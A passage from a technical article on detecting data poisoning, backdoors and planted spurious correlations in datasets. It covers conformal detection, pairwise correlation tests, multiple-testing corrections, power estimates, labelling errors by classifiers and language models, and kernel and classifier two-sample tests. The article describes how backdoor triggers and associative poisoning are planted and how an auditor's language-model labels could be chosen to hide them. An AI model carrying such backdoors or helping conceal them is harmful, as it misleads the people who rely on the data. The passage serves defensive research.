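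Suya and colleagues attribute these differences to how well the labels are separated, how much records with the same label vary, and how much room the attacker has to place poisoned records. A filter can reduce that room, so it may limit the damage even if it doesn't stop the attack. This fits the smaller rise of 21 points that Koh and colleagues saw on Enron with filters in place, though the two experiments are not directly comparable. However, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, a 2022 paper on robust training, describes common sanitisation methods as easy to break because they assume that poison lies far from clean data.

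### Provable detection of effective attacks

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that an attack that works must leave a detectable trace. Their result applies to backdoors in data with a fixed set of labels. The tester must train one model on a dataset known to be clean and another on the suspect version, then compare their predictions for the same input.

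The comparison uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. For each possible label, the tester calculates the share of known examples that fit the model no better than the new input would with that label. The prediction set contains every label whose share is above a chosen level α. If α is 0.05, the set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time, provided the order of the examples carries no information.

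The test raises an alarm if the two models' prediction sets share no label. If the two datasets are independent and neither has been manipulated, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 − (1 − α)², or 9.75% if α is 0.05.

Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if two conditions hold once the trigger is added. First, the prediction set of the model trained on clean data excludes the attacker's label, and that model scores the correct label as more plausible. Second, the prediction set of the model trained on poisoned data contains only the attacker's label. The two sets therefore share no labels, so detection follows almost directly from the definition.

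The guarantee holds however much computing power the attacker has and, unlike the method of Khaddaj and colleagues, doesn't require the trigger to be the strongest feature. It covers only attacks that meet this definition of success, so it is consistent with the proof by Pichler and colleagues that no detector can beat guessing against every attack. The tester still needs inputs that contain the trigger but doesn't have to know which ones do.

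When researchers used a small patch as the trigger and poisoned 1% of the training data, the test missed 1.2% of patched pictures in CIFAR-10 and 1.4% in a set of traffic signs. It wrongly flagged 1.6% and 0% of clean pictures, respectively. When they poisoned so few traffic signs that the trigger worked only 1.5% of the time, the test missed 99.5% of patched pictures, as expected from the definition. The test also worked against a subtler attack that makes tiny changes to training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. That attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false positive rate of 3%.

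Esfandiari and colleagues leave attacks that plant spurious correlations to future work. They say their framework can detect such attacks, but that the attacks have no straightforward success rate. A tester can count how often a backdoor's trigger produces the attacker's label, but a false link between smoking and coughing has no equivalent count because it changes the odds for many patients without making any particular prediction clearly wrong. The researchers suggest defining success in relation to a specific feature.

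The A and B data show why the existing definition doesn't work here. A model trained on the clean data gives every record a 50% chance of having B. A model trained on the manipulated data gives records with A a 60% chance and the others 40%. If the tester measures fit by these probabilities, "B" is in both models' prediction sets for every record with A, and "no B" is in both sets for every record without A, whatever α is. The two sets always share a label, so the test never raises an alarm.

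## Testing every pair of features

The A and B manipulation changes how often two features occur together. The direct way to find it is to measure their association in the suspect data and the reference data, then test whether the two values differ. The tester rarely knows which pair an attacker chose, so they must repeat the comparison for every pair. Geneticists do this to find genes that vary together in one kind of tissue but not in another, and several of the methods below come from their work.

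The procedure has six steps:

1. List the features before looking at the data, including useful derived ones, such as whether a value is missing.
2. Choose a measure of association for each type of pair.
3. Compute it in the synthetic data and the reference data, using the same categories and code for both.
4. Test whether the two values differ by more than chance would explain.
5. Correct for the number of tests.
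6. Rank the pairs by the size of the change and investigate the largest first.

The ranking matters because even trivial differences become statistically significant in a large dataset. In the earlier example, an honest generator weakened the correlation between smoking and coughing from 0.33 to 0.27. With about 12,700 records in each dataset, a test of 4,950 pairs would flag this ordinary generator error 80% of the time. The tester should therefore compare each change with the usual error for that kind of generator. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals a molecular tumor budding signature*, a cancer study, similarly required a pair of genes to show a change in correlation that was both statistically significant and above a minimum size.

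### Choosing a test

For most pairs of numerical or yes/no features, the tester can compare correlations using Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

where r is the correlation. Strong correlations vary less from sample to sample than weak ones, and the transformation evens this out, so that the sampling error of z depends almost entirely on the number of records. The test statistic is

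(z₁ − z₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records in the two datasets. This is the form in *Differential correlation network analysis identified novel metabolomics signatures for non-responders*. Anyone copying the formula from McKenzie, Katsyv and colleagues (2016), in *DGCA*, should note that it has a minus sign in the denominator, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the datasets are the same size.

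For the A and B data, r is 0.2 in the manipulated records and 0 in the reference. With 1,000 records in each, the difference in z is 0.203 and its standard error is 0.045, so the statistic is about 4.5. Chance would produce a difference this large about six times in a million.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this method on simulated data for 600 genes, in which 114 of the 179,700 pairs had different correlations under two conditions. The method found the changed pairs more accurately than two more elaborate methods. However, the researchers drew the data from bell-shaped distributions, which the formula assumes.

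Yes/no features can violate that assumption. For smoking and coughing, which are both fairly uncommon and have a correlation of 0.33, the true sampling error is about 18% larger than the formula implies. If two unmanipulated datasets both had this correlation, a test at the 5% level would flag the pair about 10% of the time. At the stricter threshold needed for 4,950 pairs, the test would flag it about 17 times as often as intended. The formula is accurate when the features are independent in both datasets, so the problem mainly affects pairs with a strong real association.

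The chi-square test suits features with several categories, such as diagnosis and hospital ward. The tester counts the records with each combination of values in each dataset, then calculates the counts expected if both datasets had the same proportions. The chi-square statistic measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones. The test can detect changes in a large table that no single correlation would summarize, but it becomes unreliable when many expected counts are below about five.

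For yes/no features, this test is less sensitive than Fisher's. With 1,000 manipulated and 1,000 reference records, the chi-square statistic for A and B is about 20. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 15 times in 100,000, roughly 25 times the probability from Fisher's test. The chi-square test is less sensitive here because it also tests for changes in how often A and B each occur, and the manipulation didn't change those frequencies.

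Mutual information can detect curved relationships, like the earlier one between age and disease. Its sampling error is hard to calculate, so the tester uses a permutation test. They combine the two datasets, randomly relabel the records as synthetic or reference while keeping the two group sizes the same, recalculate the difference in mutual information, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles, counting the real arrangement as one, that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The tester must shuffle whole records, because shuffling individual values would destroy the associations in both datasets.

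| Pair of features | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Two yes/no features | Correlation | Fisher's, or permutation if the features are rare or strongly linked |
| Two numerical features, roughly straight-line relationship | Correlation | Fisher's |
| Two numerical features that rise or fall together along a curve | Correlation of ranks | Fisher's, with 1.06 instead of 1 in each numerator under the root |
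| Two features with several categories | Table of combinations | Chi-square |
| Any pair with a more complicated relationship | Mutual information | Permutation |

According to *Construct and Compare Gene Coexpression Networks with DAPfinder and DAPview*, an article on a genetics tool, permutation tests work for any sample size but are slow. If they measure association with mutual information, they also miss an association that has only changed sign, so the tester should use correlation for yes/no features.

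### Correcting for thousands of tests

With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs. If the tester flagged every pair with a p-value below 0.05, an unmanipulated dataset would produce about 248 false alarms. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) illustrates this problem using brain recordings from a dead rat. It tested 1,275 correlations between brain regions, and without a correction for multiple tests, the rat appeared to have a network of connected regions.

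The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole dataset at or below 5%, each pair must have a p-value below 0.05 / 4,950, or about 0.00001. The Fisher statistic must then exceed 4.42 in absolute value, instead of the usual 1.96. The statistic of 4.5 for A and B only just passes, and sampling noise would push it below the threshold almost half the time.

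A permutation test needs many shuffles to reach such a small p-value. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 0.001, and passing the Bonferroni threshold would take about 99,000 shuffles. McKenzie and colleagues need fewer because they pool the shuffled results from all pairs. With 4,950 pairs, 20 shuffles provide 99,000 values for comparison. Pooling makes sense only if the shuffled results are distributed similarly across pairs.

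### How many records the test needs

Power is the probability of raising an alarm when there is manipulation of a stated size. For two datasets of equal size, the number of records needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (c + 0.84)² / (z₁ − z₂)² + 3,

where c is the threshold for the test statistic and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For 4,950 pairs, c is 4.42. A change in correlation from 0 to 0.2 gives 2 × 5.26² / 0.203² + 3, or about 1,350 records.

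| Change in correlation | One pair chosen in advance | 100 features (4,950 pairs) | 1,000 features (499,500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 385 | 1,350 | 1,850 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 1,560 | 5,500 | 7,600 |
| 0 to 0.05 | 6,300 | 22,000 | 30,000 |

The number of records needed depends far more on the size of the change than on the number of features. Halving the change roughly quadruples it, while going from 100 features to 1,000 adds less than 40%. *Identifying set-wise differential co-expression in gene expression microarray data* describes a comparison of 79,689,000 pairs of genes, with a Bonferroni threshold of about six in ten billion. Even at that threshold, about 2,400 records in each dataset would be enough to detect a change of 0.2.

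A small reference dataset often limits what the test can detect. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 synthetic records but only 200 held-back ones. A test of all 4,950 pairs would then detect a change from 0 to 0.2 only about 4% of the time. With fewer than about 675 reference records, no amount of synthetic data can give 80% power for this change, because the uncertainty in the reference remains. If the tester knows for certain that two features should be independent, they need no reference records for that pair, and 675 synthetic ones are enough.

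The tester can also give priority to the pairs that matter most. With 200 reference records, a test of one pair chosen in advance would detect the change of 0.2 about 74% of the time, compared with 4% for a test of every pair. As a compromise, the tester can divide the 5% false alarm rate, allowing 2.5% for 20 important pairs and 2.5% for the other 4,930. If the two datasets are the same size, detecting a change of 0.2 then takes about 810 records in each for an important pair and about 1,420 for any other pair. The tester has to choose the important pairs before seeing the results, or the error rates no longer hold.

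### Controlling the share of false alarms

The tester can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false alarms, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a rate of 5%, it compares the smallest with 0.05 / 4,950, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. It then flags every pair up to the last one that falls below its threshold.

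*A Permutation Approach to Testing Interactions in Many Dimensions* (2012) describes an alternative that estimates the false discovery rate by randomly shuffling the labels. If 40 pairs exceed a chosen threshold with the real labels, and an average of two exceed it after shuffling, the estimated rate is 2/40, or 5%.

If an attacker has changed only one pair, controlling the false discovery rate offers almost no advantage over Bonferroni, because the smallest p-value must fall below the same threshold. It helps more when many pairs have changed. With 50 altered pairs, detecting a change of 0.2 in about 80% of them would take roughly 930 records in each dataset instead of 1,350. An attacker could alter many pairs by replacing whole records and disturbing many other features, but a poor generator could have the same effect.

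Bonferroni is therefore better for deciding whether to raise an alarm about the dataset, while false discovery rate control is better for choosing which pairs to investigate. A list of 100 pairs flagged using false discovery rate control will typically include about five false alarms, without showing which ones they are.

### Is checking every pair feasible?

Mohus and colleagues consider a simple detector that is given the correct joint probabilities for every pair of features. By their formula, its running time is proportional to N × M², where N is the number of records and M the number of features, so doubling the features only quadruples the work. This contradicts their claim that the running time grows exponentially with the number of features, which is their reason for concluding that the detector is infeasible in practice. Growth would be exponential if the detector counted every combination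 of all the features at once, since 100 yes/no features have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but detecting a change in a pair doesn't require that.

Labeled tables are easy to check. CelebA has 40 labels per image, which makes 780 pairs. Counting every pair across the 121,599 training images takes about 95 million simple operations, or roughly a second on a laptop, compared with at least four days to train one of the image generators.

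Geneticists have tested far more pairs. A study of 500,000 genetic variants involves 125 billion pairs, and *GWIS* describes earlier claims that an exhaustive search was infeasible as "proven wrong". *Replication of epistatic DNA loci in two case-control GWAS studies* reports a test of all pairs among about 310,000 variants in 2,200 people. The test took 12 hours on one processor and less than 15 minutes on a graphics processor. EPIBLASTER, a program listed in *Chi8*, compares each pair's correlation in patients with its correlation in healthy people. Mohus and colleagues call the same comparison between synthetic and reference records infeasible.

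Their other objections are stronger. An attacker can choose features that nobody has labeled, such as the direction of light in a photograph, and a tester can't count them without labels. The tester also needs trusted joint statistics, and Mohus and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a victim to have them. A hospital can collect them from its paper charts, but a company that downloads an anonymous dataset often can't.

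### Why flagging strong associations is not enough

Mohus and colleagues propose a two-stage countermeasure. In the first stage, the defender calculates an association measure, such as mutual information, for every labeled pair and flags those with the most extreme values. In the second, the defender makes the two features in each flagged pair independent of each other by resampling records, changing labels or applying associative poisoning in reverse.

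This approach can start without reference data, but it treats a strong link as a sign of tampering. Suppose the hospital's table contains the real link between smoking and coughing, at 0.33, and a planted link between two other features, at 0.2. The first stage ranks the real link as more suspicious. If the defender flags only that pair, the second stage leaves the planted link in place and erases the real one, as the attacker did in the earlier example. If an attacker has erased the link between smoking and coughing, its mutual information is zero, so the first stage doesn't flag it.

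Mohus and colleagues note two problems besides the risk of flagging real associations. The method needs labels, and making many pairs independent could leave a much smaller and less useful dataset. They suggest anchoring the first stage to a small trusted dataset or an expert review. With a trusted dataset, the defender could flag the pairs whose associations differ most from those in the trusted data and restore the correct association instead of forcing independence.

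He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, tested a filter based on strength. They looked for words with an unusually strong link to one label, such as "negative" for film reviews, and discarded the records that contained them. Their score for a word is

(p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the label's overall share of the records, p̂ is its share among the records with the word, and n is the number of those records. The experiments used four text datasets with three kinds of backdoor, with 20% of the training data poisoned.

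In 11 of the 12 combinations, the word filter missed at most 1.2% of the poisoned records. It missed 26% in the other, where the trigger was a sentence structure in news articles. The filter discarded no clean records when the triggers were rare words in film reviews, but 26.5% of them when the trigger was a sentence structure. He and colleagues note that harmless words can also have extreme scores.

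This method suits backdoor triggers because they almost always occur with the attacker's chosen label. The planted link in the 1,000 A and B records would score only about 4.5, whereas He and colleagues set their cutoff at 18 standard deviations from the average score. The score also rises with the number of records, so a common word with a weak link to a label can outrank a rarer word with a strong one.

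Flagging by strength makes more sense if features should not be linked. *Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that no single word should reveal the correct label in a complex language task, then tests each word against the label with a Bonferroni correction. The assumption replaces reference data because it sets the correct association at zero. No such assumption holds for a patient table, since doctors collect the features because many of them are related.

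### Reading features from images and text

Images and text have to be labeled before anyone can count pairs of features, and labeling errors weaken the measured associations. Suppose two features each occur in half the images, and the classifier for each feature mislabels a random 10% of them. Each classifier's errors multiply the correlation by 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8, so a true correlation of 0.2 is measured as 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. Detecting it then takes about 2.4 times as many images, or roughly 3,300 in each dataset instead of 1,350.

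An error rate near 10% is realistic. Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 91.7% for their CelebA classifier and 90.5% for one trained on photographs of clothes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can weaken relationships even when accuracy is high.

The loss is much greater for rare features. If two features each occur in 5% of images and both classifiers are still right 90% of the time, most of the images labeled as having a feature don't have it. A correlation of 0.2 then appears as about 0.05, and detecting it takes about 22,000 images in each dataset. The tester can estimate the true correlation by labeling a sample by hand, measuring the classifiers' errors and correcting for them, but this doesn't recover the lost statistical power.

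These errors may explain part of the variation in the poisoning experiments. Mohus and colleagues report how well each classifier ranked images with a feature above images without it, where random guessing scores 0.5. The CelebA classifiers scored from 0.92 to 0.99. The classifiers for olive oil and eggs scored 0.81 and 0.86, and that pair of features showed the smallest change in correlation.

The labels used to train a classifier can also be wrong or ambiguous. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) asked two people to independently label 1,000 CelebA faces. Four of the features in the paper's results also appear in the poisoning experiments.

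| Feature | Disagreements in 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 512 |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 |
| Male | 23 |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 |

The two people agreed on high cheekbones no more often than if they had tossed coins. They agreed on open mouths, but CelebA's labels for this feature were often wrong. Wu and colleagues found errors in about 21% of images labeled as not showing an open mouth, compared with 1.6% of those labeled as showing one. If half the images have each label and the errors are unrelated to other features, these errors shrink any measured correlation with an open mouth by about a fifth. A classifier trained on these labels may learn the same mistakes and still score well when tested on those labels.

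The tester should label the synthetic and reference images with the same classifier, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that its errors affect both. If the reference images have human labels and the synthetic images have classifier labels, associations will appear weaker in the synthetic data even when they are equally strong in both. Zhang and colleagues also measured the real frequencies in images that the classifier had not trained on, since it may be unusually accurate on its training images.

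### When labelling errors create an association

According to *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, random labelling errors reduce the power to detect an association but are not expected to raise the false alarm rate. This holds if neither classifier's error rate depends on the other classifier's feature, and if the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* treats these as separate conditions because either can fail without the other.

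Suppose snow and pedestrians each appear in half the street scenes and are independent. In the synthetic images, fog covers one scene in ten and makes both classifiers output "no", which produces a false correlation of about 0.09. With 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 reference images, the corrected test would almost always flag it. The measured frequency of each feature would also fall from 50% to 45%, a useful warning. If the reference photographs contained the same fog, both correlations would shift equally and the test would find no difference.

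Surveys have a similar problem. A Swiss study, *Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, notes that some people may overreport both their conflicts and their health problems, which could make the two seem associated when they are not. It recommends measuring them from different sources. For images, a tester could use separately trained classifiers for the two features, though both might still fail on foggy images.

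Language models can make related errors when they label text. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays, some of them on several qualities at once. When a model gave several scores in one call, they shared a common impression of the essay, which educational researchers call a halo. Using a separate call for each quality halved this effect. A company checking written answers should therefore use one call to ask whether the customer mentions price and another to ask whether the reply recommends a particular product. If possible, the first call should include only the customer's question and the second only the reply.

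Agreement between two models doesn't prove that a label is correct. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, the models accept the same false claim 1% of the time. In one set of tests, which read answers from the models' internal activations, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With error rates of 10%, that would raise the figure to about 4.2% and 3.3%, so choosing models from different families helps only a little.

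*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more on their wrong answers. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two. They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without human labels, by asking two models about a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. With adjusted answer thresholds, the method detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. It can't detect cases where both models consistently choose the wrong claim.

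The choice of model and prompt can also determine the result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even with the strongest models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, most often because the labels hid a real effect. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could create a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and hide 98% of the real effects. A dishonest supplier could hide a planted association from its own audit in the same way. The tester should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing any results.

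Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. But 100 labels are too few to reliably detect moderate changes. With 100 hand-labeled records from each dataset, a test of one pair at the 5% level would detect a change in correlation from 0 to 0.2 less than a third of the time.

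### Features that nobody has listed

An automatic method can label some features that a tester would not think of. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed texts through a language model and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate concepts. The autoencoder learns these concepts without human labels, and another language model describes each one. This produced 61,521 described concepts, which form about 1.9 billion pairs.

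They scored each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two concepts occur in the same text with how often they would do so by chance. They kept only strongly linked concepts with dissimilar descriptions, to avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". In one test, they added 10 texts with planted associations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. The method found the planted associations. A language model that read the texts directly, in ten random orders, found them in only some of those orders.

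Jiang and colleagues also searched the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, a public language model. They found that maths questions in a particular format tended to have replies containing "I hope it is correct", and that the model had learned to use the phrase when given such questions.

Like the countermeasure that Mohus and colleagues propose, this search looks for strong associations within one dataset, so it also finds natural ones. In a large collection of web text, it found a link between software and a question-and-answer style because the collection included a popular programming forum. It can also miss moderate changes. The planted link between A and B would score about 0.15, below the 0.6 cutoff that Jiang and colleagues used when they checked how many of the pairs were truly linked.

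A tester with reference texts could instead label both datasets with the same autoencoder and compare every pair's correlation between them. If the concepts were common and the labels accurate, about 2,750 texts in each dataset would be enough to detect a change in correlation from 0 to 0.2 among 1.9 billion pairs. Rare concepts would need many more.

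## Testing whole datasets and dependencies among three or more features

An attacker can tamper with a dataset without changing the joint distribution of any two features. Suppose 1,000 records describe 500 women and 500 men, and features A and B each occur in half the records for each sex, independently of each other. Among the women, the attacker swaps the values of B between 25 records that have only A and 25 that have only B, as in the earlier example. Among the men, the attacker does the reverse, turning 25 records with both features and 25 with neither into records with only one. The 50 swaps alter 100 records, as many as in the A and B data, and produce these shares of the whole dataset.

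| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Men | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The correlation between A and B is now 0.2 among women and −0.2 among men, but still 0 in the whole dataset. Sex is also independent of each feature. Women with A make up 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 of the records, which equals 0.5 × 0.5, as independence requires, and the same holds for B. Testing every pair therefore finds nothing, however many records the tester has. Takemura and Hara proved that any single exchange must change some two-feature count, but here the changes made among women cancel those made among men.

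Testing the women and men separately reveals the change. If A and B were independent among the 500 women, each combination of A and B would contain about 125 of them. The actual counts each differ from 125 by 25, so the chi-square statistic is 4 × 25² / 125 = 20. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about eight times in a million. The result for the men is the same.

With a reference dataset of 1,000 records, the Fisher statistic for either group alone is 3.2, well below the threshold of 4.42 for 4,950 pairs. Testing whether the gap between the women's and the men's correlations has changed is more powerful and gives a statistic of 4.5. Both tests are worth running, because an attacker may have altered only one group.

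This is a higher-order dependence, meaning one among three or more features that does not appear in any pair of them. Sex has no special role in it. If "woman" is treated as a third feature, C, then 60% of the records have an odd number of the three features, up from 50% before the manipulation. Whether a count is odd or even is called its parity. With 600 odd records and 400 even ones, the chi-square statistic is 40, the same as for the pair in the A and B data, so the evidence is just as strong if the tester knows which three features to combine.

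### Comparing whole datasets with a kernel

A two-sample test can compare two datasets without anyone choosing a combination of features. One widely used version measures similarity between records with a function called a kernel. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) traces it to Gretton and colleagues in 2007 and gives the formula for its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

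MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

Here X and X′ are random synthetic records, Y and Y′ are random reference records, k is the kernel and E is an average. If both datasets come from the same distribution, records are as similar across the datasets as within them, and the result is zero. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a kernel. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between two records and σ, the bandwidth, controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Many testers set σ to the median distance between records.
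2. Find the average similarity among synthetic records, among reference records and between the two, leaving out comparisons of a record with itself.
3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
4. Run a permutation test, and raise an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes the resulting test as universally consistent, meaning that it detects any difference given enough records. Such differences include the subgroup reversal and the planted link between A and B.

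The kernel test can need a very large number of records to detect the manipulation. If A and B were the only features and each sample had 1,000 records, it would catch the manipulation about 60% of the time, while Fisher's test would almost always catch it. The kernel test has less power because it is also sensitive to changes in how often A and B each occur, and gives those changes more weight.

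The weights are easy to write out for yes/no features that each occur in half the records. MMD² is then a sum over every possible set of features, in which each set contributes its weight times the square of its change. For a pair, the change is the difference in correlation. For a triple, it is the corresponding difference in parity, which is 0.2 in the subgroup reversal. With 100 independent features and the median bandwidth, the weights are:

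- 0.003 for a single feature
- 0.000015 for a pair
- 0.000000076 for a triple.

Each additional feature divides the weight by 200. The planted link adds about 0.0000006 to MMD², half as much as raising one feature's share from 50% to 51% would. The table shows roughly how many records each dataset would need for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| Test, with 100 features | Pair changes by 0.2 | Triple changes by 0.2 |
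|---|---|---|
| Every set of that size, Bonferroni correction | 1,350 | 1,730 |
| Kernel test, best bandwidth for this change | 22,000 | 145,000 |
| Kernel test, median bandwidth | 360,000 | 70 million |

The best bandwidth is about a fifth of the median distance for the pair and slightly less for the triple, but the tester would need to know what they were looking for to choose it. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* combines several kernels, so the result depends less on any single choice. Combining kernels doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the other 98 features add noise and no signal.

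Research on high-dimensional data supports this calculation. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show that the power of these tests falls polynomially with the number of features when the comparison is fair. They argue that some experiments are unfair because each added feature makes the datasets more different. They attribute part of the belief that kernel tests keep their power as features are added to a confusion between estimating MMD, which can remain easy, and deciding whether it is zero, which gets harder as the true value shrinks.

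Computing time is another constraint, because the test compares every record with every other. Two datasets of 100,000 records each require about 20 billion comparisons before any shuffling. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) presents a faster version that approximates the kernel, though the added speed does not strengthen a weak signal.

A kernel test that detects no difference is therefore poor evidence that two wide tables match. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) addresses part of this problem by requiring evidence that the discrepancy is smaller than a margin the tester chooses. But if the margin is in units of MMD and the tables have 100 features, any margin loose enough to accept a one-point shift in a single feature would also accept the planted link.

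### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) replaces the kernel with a classifier. The tester mixes equal numbers of synthetic and reference records, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to predict which dataset each record came from, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the datasets come from the same distribution, a classifier can exceed 50% accuracy only by chance. Many quality reports include a similar score, but a test also calculates how far above 50% the accuracy could rise by chance.

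The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach is ½ plus half the total variation distance. For the A and B data, the distance is 0.10, so the limit is 55%. The best rule calls a record synthetic when A and B match. For 80% power at a one-sided 5% level, the number of held-out records must be about

((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 620,

half of them from each dataset. The subgroup reversal has the same distance, so it has the same limit of 55% and also needs about 620 held-out records.

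Those figures assume that the classifier has learned the rule. Logistic regression on the separate columns can't learn it. A decision tree could represent the rule, but it usually chooses one feature at a time, and neither A nor B alone separates the datasets. With 100 features to choose from, the split criterion doesn't favor starting with either of them.

If a classifier trains on 1,000 records from each dataset and weights each of the 4,950 pairs by the difference in correlation it finds, the planted pair gets a weight of about 0.2 and a typical other pair only about 0.04. But the other 4,949 weights are due to chance, and their combined noise nearly hides the planted pair. The classifier would be right about 50.3% of the time, and confirming that this is better than guessing would take roughly 240,000 held-out records. Methods that keep only a few pairs do better, but they come close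 to testing each pair separately.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two more drawbacks: the test cannot use the whole sample to calculate its statistic, and accuracy can only take discrete values, which reduces power somewhat. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident the classifier is. Suppose 5% of synthetic records contain a combination that never occurs in the reference data, and the rest match perfectly. The best possible accuracy is 52.5%, and distinguishing that from chance takes about 2,500 held-out records. A test that only counts how often the combination occurs would need about 270. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) recovers much of this information by using the classifier's probabilities. This approximates the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

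Despite its weaknesses, a classifier works on almost any kind of data, and the tester can inspect the records it classified with the most confidence. As with a single correlation, the tester should compare the result of a kernel or classifier test with results for unmanipulated tables from the same kind of generator.

### Testing whether groups of features are independent

Sometimes the tester knows that certain features should be unrelated, such as a randomly assigned treatment and everything recorded before it. An independence test can check this using only the synthetic data. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* notes that such specialized tests may have more power than a general two-sample test.

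The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) is the squared MMD between the actual joint distribution and the one that would result if the two groups of features were independent. To calculate it, the tester makes one table of similarities between all pairs of records using the first group of features, and another using the second group. In each table, the tester subtracts every row's and column's average and adds back the overall average. HSIC is then

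(1 / n²) Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ,

where K and L are the two adjusted tables and n is the number of records. A large value means that records which are alike in one group of features tend to be alike in the other. Shuffling one group of features among the records shows how large the value would be by chance.

Distance covariance follows the same recipe with distances in place of similarities. If V(X, Y) is the result for groups X and Y, the distance correlation is

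√(V(X, Y) / √(V(X, X) × V(Y, Y))).

Distance correlation runs from 0 to 1. For two yes/no features, it equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so it adds nothing to the test of A against B. But it can also compare groups of features. In the subgroup reversal, sex has a distance correlation of 0 with A and 0 with B, but about 0.11 with A and B taken together.

That advantage fades in tables with many features. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) finds that a test of independence based on distance correlation has only trivial power when two high-dimensional groups of features are dependent but no feature in one is correlated with any feature in the other. The subgroup reversal has this form. Testing sex against 99 other features at once would therefore be a poor way to find it, but testing sex against each pair of those features takes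 only 4,851 tests.

### How far an exhaustive search can go

A tester who doesn't know which features to check can test every set of a given size. The number of sets grows quickly with size, and 100 features have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. For each set, the tester compares the two datasets by the share of records that have an odd number of the set's features. The table assumes yes/no features that each occur in half the records, one set whose parity changes by 0.2 on the scale of correlation, and a Bonferroni correction for all sets of that size. The times assume 100 million simple counts per second, roughly a laptop's speed.

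| Features in the set | Sets to test | Records needed in each dataset | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 1,350 | Under a second |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1,730 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 75 million | 2,400 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 3,720 | 41 years |
| Any number | 10³⁰ | 7,800 | 6 × 10¹⁸ years |

Computation limits this search far more than the number of records does. Fewer than 8,000 records in each dataset contain enough information to find one altered set among all 10³⁰ sets of features, but no computer could carry out the search. For small sets, the number of records is the main limit. Checking every triple in a table of 100 features takes so little computation that a tester with a few thousand records has little reason to skip it.

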